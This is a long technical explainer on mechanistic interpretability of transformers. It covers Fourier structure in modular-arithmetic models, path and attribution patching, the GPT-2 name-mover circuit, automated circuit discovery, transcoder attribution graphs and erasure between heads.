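Multiplying out the first entry gives $\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$. This has the same form as $g u_{42}$, whose two coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. So $g u_{42}$ is close to a multiple of $\cos(w_{42}(a+b))$. If both coefficients had been positive, it would have been close to a multiple of $\cos(w_{42}(a-b))$. The second entry gives the matching formula for $\sin(\theta+\varphi)$. A single cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten numbers.

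Using the first formula again, with $\theta = w_k(a+b)$ and $\varphi = -w_k c$, gives

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) = \cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\cos(w_k c) + \sin\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\sin(w_k c).$$

The neurons supply the factors that depend on $a+b$, and the neuron-to-logit matrix supplies the factors that depend on $c$. According to the blog post *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, this shows that the sum is present in the activations but doesn't explain how the model computes it.

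### How the neurons multiply

The formula for $g u_{42}$ contains products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$. A weighted sum can't produce these products, so the analyst has to look at the nonlinear steps. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with nine terms at a single frequency: a constant, the sine and cosine of each input, and the four products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Balcells counted 44 neurons at frequency 14, 93 at 35, 145 at 41, 87 at 42 and 64 at 52. The other 79 fire on nearly every prompt. Removing them raised the loss only to $1.1 \cdot 10^{-6}$, and nobody has fully explained what they do.

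A single neuron reveals little about the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up by Nanda, gives the formula for neuron 0. Its largest waves depend on $a$ alone or $b$ alone, with a coefficient of −76. Its cosine product has a coefficient of −10 and its sine product has 38, so together they mix $\cos(w_{42}(a+b))$ and $\cos(w_{42}(a-b))$. The unwanted terms cancel only when the neuron-to-logit matrix sums many neurons.

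ReLU can produce products because the effect of one input depends on whether the other has already pushed the pre-activation above zero. The same write-up gives an approximation:

$$\text{ReLU}(0.5 + \cos wa + \cos wb) \approx 0.71 + 0.695\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) + 0.43 \cos wa \cos wb .$$

This shows that a product appears, but not why the neurons' products combine so neatly. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered that question for a variant that adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to $a$ and $b$. Averaging two waves gives a wave in half the sum:

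$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} .$$

The neurons then have to double its frequency, which ReLU does as a by-product of cutting off the negative half:

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac12\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \dots$$

Each neuron receives the wave with its own shift $\varphi$, and its output weights have a shift of $2\varphi$. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons cancels everything except the doubled wave. Yip and colleagues describe the sum as a numerical approximation to an integral:

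$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

In the trained weights, the output shift was almost exactly twice the input shift, and a straight-line fit explained over 99% of the variance. In this variant, the size of the logits still depends on the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$, so the variant uses a different algorithm from the main model. The explanation therefore only partly accounts for the main model's neurons.

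### Heads and embeddings

In the main model, the attention heads do some of the multiplying before the neurons do. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues found that the strength on $a$ is close to

$$A_a \approx 0.5 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb),$$

with one frequency per head. This formula explains at least 97.9% of the variance in every head. Since the head multiplies $A_a$ by what it carries over from $a$, and that content is also made of waves, its output contains products of waves in $a$ and $b$. Heads 0 and 2 work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52.

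The attention of heads 1 and 3 varies at frequency 42 in opposite directions, and the two heads copy almost the same content. Their attention to each number adds up to about 1, so together they pass on both numbers at a constant strength. An analyst who studied only head 1 would describe a pattern that head 3 cancels.

The waves start in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which also has a sixth frequency that the later parts of the model hardly use. Each token has its own row in $W_E$, so a column can hold any function of the number, including a cosine, without any calculation.

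### Replacement and ablation tests

Nanda and colleagues measured these losses in their replacement and ablation tests:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.48 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the attention softmax with a straight-line fit | $2.12 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | $1.19 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
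| Keep only the cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$ in the activations | $5.54 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five waves | $4.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten directions from the activations | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions raises the loss above 4.73, the loss from giving every answer equal probability. This happens because the remaining logits still favour some answers over others for reasons unrelated to which one is correct, and misplaced confidence increases the loss.

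Four more models, trained from different random starting points, each had three or four key frequencies, and the frequencies differed between models. Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others lowered it from about $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to about $6 \cdot 10^{-8}$.

### Why keeping only part of a model can improve it

It may seem odd that a model gets better when an analyst throws away part of its activations. Suppose the right answer leads its rivals by 16 on every prompt, which gives a loss of about $e^{-16} = 1.1 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Now add something irrelevant that raises the lead by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. The average lead is still 16, but the loss becomes

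$$e^{-16} \cdot \frac{e^{2} + e^{-2}}{2} \approx 3.8\, e^{-16},$$

because the prompts with a smaller lead dominate the average. Removing the irrelevant part would cut the loss by almost three quarters. In the addition model, some of this noise may be left over from early in training, when the model memorised its training examples before it learned the general method.

The improvements are also smaller than they look, because the loss halves when the correct logit's lead of about 15 grows by only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. Scaling up every logit by 5% would do the same without changing the mechanism, so the analyst should check whether a replacement has simply enlarged the logits. Removing the ten directions, by contrast, eliminates the whole lead.

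Balcells says that the improvement in a similar test fails to disprove the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. That is a fair reading, though the tests differ in strength. The ten directions are computed from the weights alone, without the right answers. But keeping only functions of $a+b$ amounts to averaging over prompts with the same sum, which would remove noise from almost any model that adds well, whatever its mechanism. The lower loss in that row of the table is therefore weaker evidence than the loss of $1.19 \cdot 10^{-7}$ for the ten directions. Neither test shows how the neurons multiply, because both keep products that the model has already computed.

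### The choice of coordinates

The account depends on describing numbers as waves. The evidence for it is that a few waves account for nearly everything in the weights. Being able to write the weights as waves is not evidence by itself, because a Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers that way. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* notes that we would expect a roughly uniform spectrum if the model had no special connection to waves. In a replication with addition modulo 97, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five frequencies, counting the constant, held 98.5% of the energy (the sum of squares) in a transformer's embedding. An even spread would have given them about 10%.

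According to Nanda and colleagues, co-author Tom Lieberum found the repeating patterns inside the model early in the project, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm behind them. Putting the numbers in their usual order makes such patterns easy to see in an addition model but hides them in a multiplication model, which misled researchers for some time.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a few dominant frequencies in models trained on modular addition. In multiplication models, it found a bias towards cosines or sines instead. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the multiplication spectrum looked dense, as if every frequency were needed, because of the order in which the numbers were arranged.

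### Multiplication as addition of exponents

For any prime, the powers of a suitable number run through all the nonzero remainders. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 do this:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The discrete logarithm of a number modulo 7 is the exponent that turns 3 into that number. The exponents of 4 and 5 happen to be 4 and 5, so multiplying the two numbers means adding 4 and 5 to get 9. Exponents repeat every 6 steps, so 9 is the same as 3, and the answer is $3^3$, which is 6 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since $4 \times 5 = 20$, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. Multiplication becomes addition of positions, counted from 0, once the numbers are in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

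A wave that is smooth in that order looks jumbled in the usual one. A cosine with one cycle over the six exponents has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. The same values listed for the numbers 1 to 6 are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, and a Fourier transform then needs several frequencies to describe the one wave.

Nguyen trained a transformer of the same size as the addition model to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, then sorted the rows of its embedding by their exponents as powers of 3. The Gini coefficient of the spectrum, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single one dominates, rose from 0.071 to 0.579. Four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. With the numbers in their usual order, no neuron had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency, but in the new order 496 of the 512 neurons did. Writing $d(a)$ for the exponent of $a$, the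 proposed formula for the logits is

$$\ell_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{112}\big(d(a)+d(b)-d(c)\big)\Big),$$

which is the addition formula with exponents in place of numbers.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, had already used the same reordering to reveal regular structure in kernel machines and one-hidden-layer networks that multiply modulo 61. Nguyen's contribution was to apply the idea to a transformer's spectrum. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs with modulus 113. The evidence for multiplication is less complete than for addition because Nguyen does not report the model's loss after replacing or removing the proposed parts.

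### Finding the right coordinates

An analyst may be able to tell that the token order is wrong before knowing the right one. Reordering the tokens rearranges the rows of $W_E$ without changing its singular values, which measure how many independent directions the rows use. Nguyen's embedding has an effective rank of 10.3 out of a possible 112. A low rank alongside a dense Fourier spectrum suggests that the current order hides a simple structure in the model.

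The analyst may then be able to read the order of the tokens from the model's geometry, because the two directions that belong to one frequency place the tokens in order around a circle. This gives the full order only if the frequency puts every token at a different point. In Nguyen's model, frequency 47 would do so for all 112 tokens, whereas frequency 8 would put them at only 14 points, with eight tokens at each. The main directions of an embedding can also mix several frequencies, which the analyst would have to separate first.

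Another approach is to look for a change to the input that has a simple effect on the answer. In addition, raising $a$ by 1 raises the answer by 1. In multiplication, tripling $a$ triples the answer. Starting at 1 and tripling repeatedly gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on, which lists the numbers in order of their exponents. This approach requires knowing the task, but not how the model solves it. Any other suitable multiplier would also work, because changing it only renames the frequencies.

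Some theory supports this. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, if a group of transformations leaves a network's output unchanged, the network's weights form the Fourier transform for that group. It also shows that an analyst can recover an unknown group's structure from such weights. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) similarly uses sparsity to detect unknown continuous symmetries.

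Sparsity is still only a guide. Nanda and colleagues trained some addition models with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and two of these models had almost no loss but far less sparse embeddings. A spectrum can therefore be dense even in the right coordinates. An analyst who tries many orders and keeps the sparsest will also find some sparsity by chance. A good safeguard is to choose the order using one part of the model and test it on another. Nguyen's result passes a check of this kind, because the order that makes the embedding sparse also gives nearly every neuron a single frequency.

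## Tracing back through several layers

The addition and subtraction models have a single layer, so their heads read the input tokens directly and the trace ends there. In a deeper model, a head reads a residual stream that also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. Splitting the logits shows which parts contributed directly to the answer but not what caused those contributions, because a head that adds nothing directly to the logits can still control where a later head attends.

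Write $x_i^l$, as before, for the stream at position $i$ as layer $l$ receives it. Each of these vectors is a sum of an embedding and earlier outputs. An earlier part can therefore affect the head through its query $x_{\text{end}}^l W_Q$, through a key $x_i^l W_K$ or through a value $x_i^l W_V$, and different parts often supply each of these. This makes the procedure recursive:

1. Find the parts with a large direct effect on the chosen output, such as a logit difference.
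2. Treat those parts as the new targets. A head has three kinds of input to explain (queries, keys and values), and a neuron has one (its pre-activation).
3. For each input, find the earlier parts that write to it and that matter for the output.
4. Repeat until only token embeddings and constants remain.

Even a small language model has an enormous number of possible routes from a token to the logits. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. In each layer, a route can pass through any one head or skip the layer, which gives $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion, before counting the MLP layers. The analyst has to discard nearly all of them at step 3.

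### Activation patching and path patching

Researchers can split an attention score into terms using the weights alone, but a change in the score passes through a softmax and the later layers before it reaches the logits. They therefore usually measure the effect by experiment. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace one activation with its value from a similar prompt, and recompute everything that depends on it.

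Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses two copies of an unfinished sentence about John and Mary, one in which John gives away a bag and one in which Mary does. Moving the residual stream from the first prompt into a run on the second, one layer and position at a time, shows where the model holds the information about who is giving. That information is at the giver's name in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

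The direction of the swap affects what the experiment can detect. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one of them in a failing run fixes the answer, but damaging one in a working run changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring one isn't enough to fix the answer, but damaging one breaks it. Nanda also warns that damage can look like a partial repair. If the logit difference is −3 on one prompt and +3 on the other, wiping out the logits brings it to 0, which looks like recovering half of the effect.

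Activation patching measures a total effect, so it can't show which later part a head acts through. Path patching can. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to test the connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver, which may be the final stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
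2. Do the same for a second prompt. For the name task, this has the same template but three unrelated names, so no name repeats.
3. Run the original prompt with every head held at its saved value, except the sender, which gets its value from the second prompt. Recompute the MLP layers and normalisation, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt again with the recorded input in place at the receiver, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the connection.

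Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through an intermediate head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a head's direct effect here includes its effect through those layers. Direct logit attribution assigns that portion to the MLP layers, so the two methods can rank heads differently.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues' example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. They labelled heads by layer and number, counting from 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

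Wang and colleagues began with the logits and used path patching to find the heads with a large direct effect on them. There were only a few, all in the last layers. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attend from the last token to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output weights, and applied the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

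The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the next step was to explain why they attend to "Mary". The keys at "Mary" can't explain it, because GPT-2's heads can't attend to later tokens and so nothing at that position can depend on the second "John". That leaves the queries at the last token. Path patching to those queries found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend to the second "John" with an average strength of 0.51. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John.

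These heads could be passing on John's name or his place in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With random names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original repeated name but the first two names exchanged, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Across six such combinations, it was close to

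$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for random names. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the position they report is that of the first. Some earlier head must have brought this information over, which makes their values the next target. Four heads had a significant effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word just after the first "John". They are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Altering the position signal in the outputs of these two groups lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition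 heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect. (Tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys added three less clear-cut heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.)

An induction head can attend to the word after "John" only if that position contains information about the word before it. Path patching to the induction heads' keys at that position identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token and supply this information. The trace has now reached heads that can work from the tokens and their positions.

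The table shows the effect of removing a whole class from the circuit. The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in these tests, although the paper's main text implies 3.10.

| Class | Heads | Target that led to them | Logit difference without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries | 0.24 |
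| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S-inhibition values and keys | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S-inhibition values and keys | 0.97 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys | 1.31 |

Eight backup heads bring the total to 26 heads in seven classes. Removing the name movers does little damage because these backup heads take over. Removing the S-inhibition heads does the most damage, yet they did not stand out in the test on the logits, so an analyst who stopped after one pass of attribution would have missed them.

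Wang and colleagues chose which branches to follow and left out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions but leaves much of the processing at each position unexplained.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the circuits for the name task and a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their most important heads. Making the inactive part of the coloured-objects circuit behave as it does in the name task raised accuracy on the coloured-objects task from 49.6% to 93.7%, which is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads and name movers work as a unit.

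### Pruning connections automatically

Researchers found the name circuit by running many experiments and judging the results of each one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input can receive a connection from every earlier part of the model, so GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections.

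ACDC starts at the output and works back. At each node, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces what they carry with values from a corrupted prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection for good when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

where $D_{KL}$ compares the output probabilities and $\tau$ is a threshold that the analyst sets.

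Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. It kept 68 connections, all of which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found by hand. The 68 connections covered all five types of component in the circuit from that earlier work.

The algorithm saves human effort but has to run the model once for every connection it tests. Its result also depends on several arbitrary choices. If either of two heads would be enough, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, which is now essential, so the finished graph shows only one of the model's two routes. Conmy and colleagues found a case in which the order of testing changed the result. They also tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced activations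 with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts.

The choice of metric affects which heads survive. When ACDC used the logit difference as its metric in the name task, it never recovered the negative heads, because deleting them improves the score. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. A small threshold doesn't guarantee a small total error. Each deletion adds less than $\tau$ to the divergence, so 30,000 deletions can add almost $30{,}000\,\tau$, or nearly 300 for a threshold of 0.01. The analyst also needs to measure the finished circuit's divergence.

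### Replacing the experiments with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the result of every patch from three passes through the model. Nanda runs both prompts forward, then computes the gradient of the chosen output $m$ with respect to every activation on the corrupted prompt. For an activation $a$, the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right)^{T},$$

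with the gradient taken at the corrupted value. In GPT-2 XL, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. The gradient method costs about as much as four, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

Attribution patching is fast because it treats the model as linear. On the name task, Nanda found that its estimates agreed well with real patches for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most layer outputs. The estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, where a patch makes a large change relative to the rest of the stream.

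The attention softmax can make a gradient estimate wrong. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and a patch raises the correct position's score from 5 below the other's to 5 above it. The head's attention to the correct position rises from 0.007 to 0.993. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0066, so the gradient predicts a rise of only $10 \times 0.0066 \approx 0.07$. The estimate would therefore make an essential connection look unimportant.

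Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and suggests checking the highest-ranked activations with real patches. This check catches activations that look important but aren't, but not important ones that the gradient missed. Missing those is the more serious mistake when the aim is to narrow a search. Real patches on a coarser scale, such as a whole layer at a time, are a sensible way to look for them.

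### Attribution graphs over learned features

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and single neurons often mix several functions. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using few active units at a time. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

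$$a^l = \text{JumpReLU}(x^l W_{enc}^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l' \le l} a^{l'} W_{dec}^{l' \to l} .$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and $\hat y^l$ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer $l$. When the substitute replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model, the top token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts.

To explain one prompt exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The pre-activation of a feature $t$ is then linear in everything before it:

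$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

The sum runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. A final step of the same kind gives the logits. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through the fixed heads and the residual stream, so the analyst doesn't have to list the routes. The terms form an attribution graph, which the analyst reads from the logit back to the tokens. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that builds such graphs for popular open-weight models.

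Ameisen and colleagues trace how their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for saying that word's first letter, and all three lead to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

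This omission would be serious in the name circuit. With the attention patterns fixed, a graph could trace "Mary" in the output to "Mary" in the prompt, since the name movers copy it. But it would leave out the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers' queries, and the effect of the previous token heads on the induction heads' keys. To recover these steps, the analyst has to trace the attention scores separately, as Kamath and colleagues did for "Aunt Sally".

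### A test on the greater-than task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on GPT-2 small's greater-than task, where the results can be compared with the earlier manual analysis. In that analysis, MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest logits, it selected the 16 features with the largest contributions. It then measured each feature's direct contribution to every possible answer for about 100 starting years.

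The method found relevant features without any manual patching. The top contributor to the answer "18" was a layer-8 feature that, in ordinary text, fires before the later years in a list of dates. Several other features raised the logits of large numbers and lowered those of small ones.

The features showed the comparison between years less clearly. The layer-8 feature raised late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it supported 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features were too narrow. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was exactly 11. One feature favoured small numbers, another raised even numbers after odd starting years, and a third raised multiples of five. The manual analysis had no clear counterparts to the number-pattern features.

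Some of this is probably due to the design. Selecting features on a prompt about 1711 favours those that respond to 11, and a different starting year might bring up a different set. Goodfire suggests pooling several prompts. Goodfire also examined features only at the last position, so the account leaves out how information about the year reaches that position. On this evidence, an attribution graph is a good way to find candidate features, but here it didn't recover the rule the neurons follow.

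### How errors grow with depth

Each step back omits part of the effect, and the omissions add up. Suppose an effect passes through three stages, with four heads sharing it equally at each. A single chain of heads then carries $1/4^3$, or 1.6%, of the total. A threshold of 2% would discard all 64 chains, although together they carry the whole effect. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by patching a head's connections to a whole class of receivers at once. In the example, each head would then carry 25% at every stage, but the analyst must already know which heads belong together.

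Unexplained error also compounds with each step. If features supplied 90% of the input to every target and error terms the rest, features would account for only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, after four steps. An error term has no inputs in an attribution graph, so the trace stops there. Pruning with Ameisen and colleagues' default settings reduces the explained behaviour by a further 20%. It cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, but the remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

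The name circuit shows this kind of loss, and it shows that the right connections between heads are harder to list than the heads themselves. Variengien, who co-wrote the paper on the circuit, later kept only the direct interactions between its heads, plus every route from the embeddings to its entry points. The logit difference fell to 0.83, about 22% of the original. Variengien still thinks the circuit may be one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concludes that many more paths matter and that there is no good way to describe them briefly.

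### An elliptic-curve model

Analysts can limit these losses by studying a shallow model. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank is the number of independent rational solutions that each generate infinitely many others. The model takes 128 numbers called Frobenius traces as input and is about 99% accurate. For most primes $p$, the trace $a_p$ is $p + 1$ minus the number of solutions modulo $p$, counting one at infinity.

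Konda broke the difference between the two output logits into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. Across 50 trained models, the last MLP layer's average contribution was 3.2 times that of the first MLP layer and 7.5 times that of a single head. This narrowed the search to 512 neurons in a representative model.

Output weights were a poor guide to which of these neurons mattered. None of the ten neurons with the largest weights on the logit difference was among the 100 whose activations best separated the two ranks. Konda measured separation by the probability that a random rank-0 curve scores higher than a random rank-1 curve, so 0.5 is chance. The combined contributions of the five neurons with the largest weights scored at most 0.507, while a classifier trained on the 20 neurons with the most distinctive activations scored 0.992. Neuron B in the earlier table of invented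 neurons was the reverse case, with high activations and almost no weight.

The results show that ranking by weight is a bad way to find the mechanism. They are weaker evidence for Konda's view that the model uses its neurons suboptimally, because the full model scored at least 0.999.

The next step back was to fit each neuron's pre-activation with a weighted sum of the traces at primes. For the top neuron, the fit explained 89% of the variance, and its weights closely followed

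$$\frac{\log p}{p \log B},$$

with a correlation of 0.952. Here $B$ is the upper limit on the primes. These are the weights in the Mestre–Nagao sum, a known formula for estimating rank, which tends towards $\tfrac12$ for rank 0 and $-\tfrac12$ for rank 1. The neuron is usually on for rank-0 curves and off for rank-1 curves. Together, the 20 neurons add an average of 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves, but only 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The model therefore recognises rank 1 by a lack of evidence for rank 0, much as the subtraction model predicts plus when it finds no evidence for minus.

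The fit goes straight from the inputs to the last layer's neurons, so it describes what they compute but not how the first layer contributes. Attention strengths don't show this either. In the first-layer head that Konda tabulated, the trace for 11 received an attention strength of 0.101, but patching it had an effect below 0.01. The trace for 31 received an attention strength below 0.01 but had the largest patching effect, 0.034.

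### Addition neurons in Llama

In a large model, the analyst has to choose a smaller part of the computation to trace. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It identifies 28 neurons that help with both these questions and ordinary addition, but its analysis doesn't start from the logits.

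They trained a matrix $R$ to pick out a small subspace of the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then exchanged only that subspace between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as expected. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, exchanging the starting month worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, its success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while exchanging the answer began to work almost perfectly. The MLP in layer 18 must therefore combine the inputs.

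The subspace that carries the answer then took the place of the logits as the target. If $d_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes, the fraction of its length that falls in the subspace is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\lVert d_j R \rVert}{\lVert d_j \rVert} .$$

For ordinary addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, had $\omega_j$ above 0.4. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of those additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that handle such sums.

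The neurons' activations are periodic, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to directions that represent the sum with the same period. These periods suit decimal addition rather than a 12-month cycle. The model seems to compute $6 + 8 = 14$ first and convert 14 to "February" later. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the answer subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model often answered "February".

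The logits would have been an awkward place to start because the 28 neurons write the number 14 in a form that later layers must convert. Their direct contribution to the logit of "February" may therefore be small even though the answer depends on them. An intermediate target avoids that problem, but the analyst then has to explain the conversion separately, which Feucht and colleagues left for future work. When they moved the answer subspace from month questions that the model got wrong into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes on month questions happen during the conversion.

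## When later parts undo or replace earlier ones

Suppose head A adds 2 to the answer's logit, and head B, in a later layer, reads A's output from the residual stream and subtracts 1.5 in response. Direct logit attribution measures A's direct effect, which is 2. But if an analyst removes A, B also stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.5, which is A's total effect.

You would get the same two numbers from a very different model, in which B normally adds nothing but adds 1.5 when A's output is missing. Removing A still lowers the logit by only 0.5, even though A supplies 2 in a normal run. If B instead subtracts 1.5 regardless of A's output, removing A lowers the logit by 2.

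| Relation between the heads | A adds | B adds | B adds without A | Change in the logit on removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: B cancels A's output | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Backup: B fills in for A | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Independent: B ignores A | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

A's attribution is 2 in every row. To tell the cases apart, the analyst needs to know what B contributes with and without A. In a one-layer model, only the neurons can respond to a head this way, because all the heads read the same starting vectors. Each further layer adds more parts that can respond to earlier ones.

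### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some parts of a transformer clear space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the heads and neurons that use it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 numbers. To see how much of a part's output $v$ was still present in a later stream $x$, they used the projection ratio

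$$\text{PR}(x, v) = \frac{x\,v^T}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

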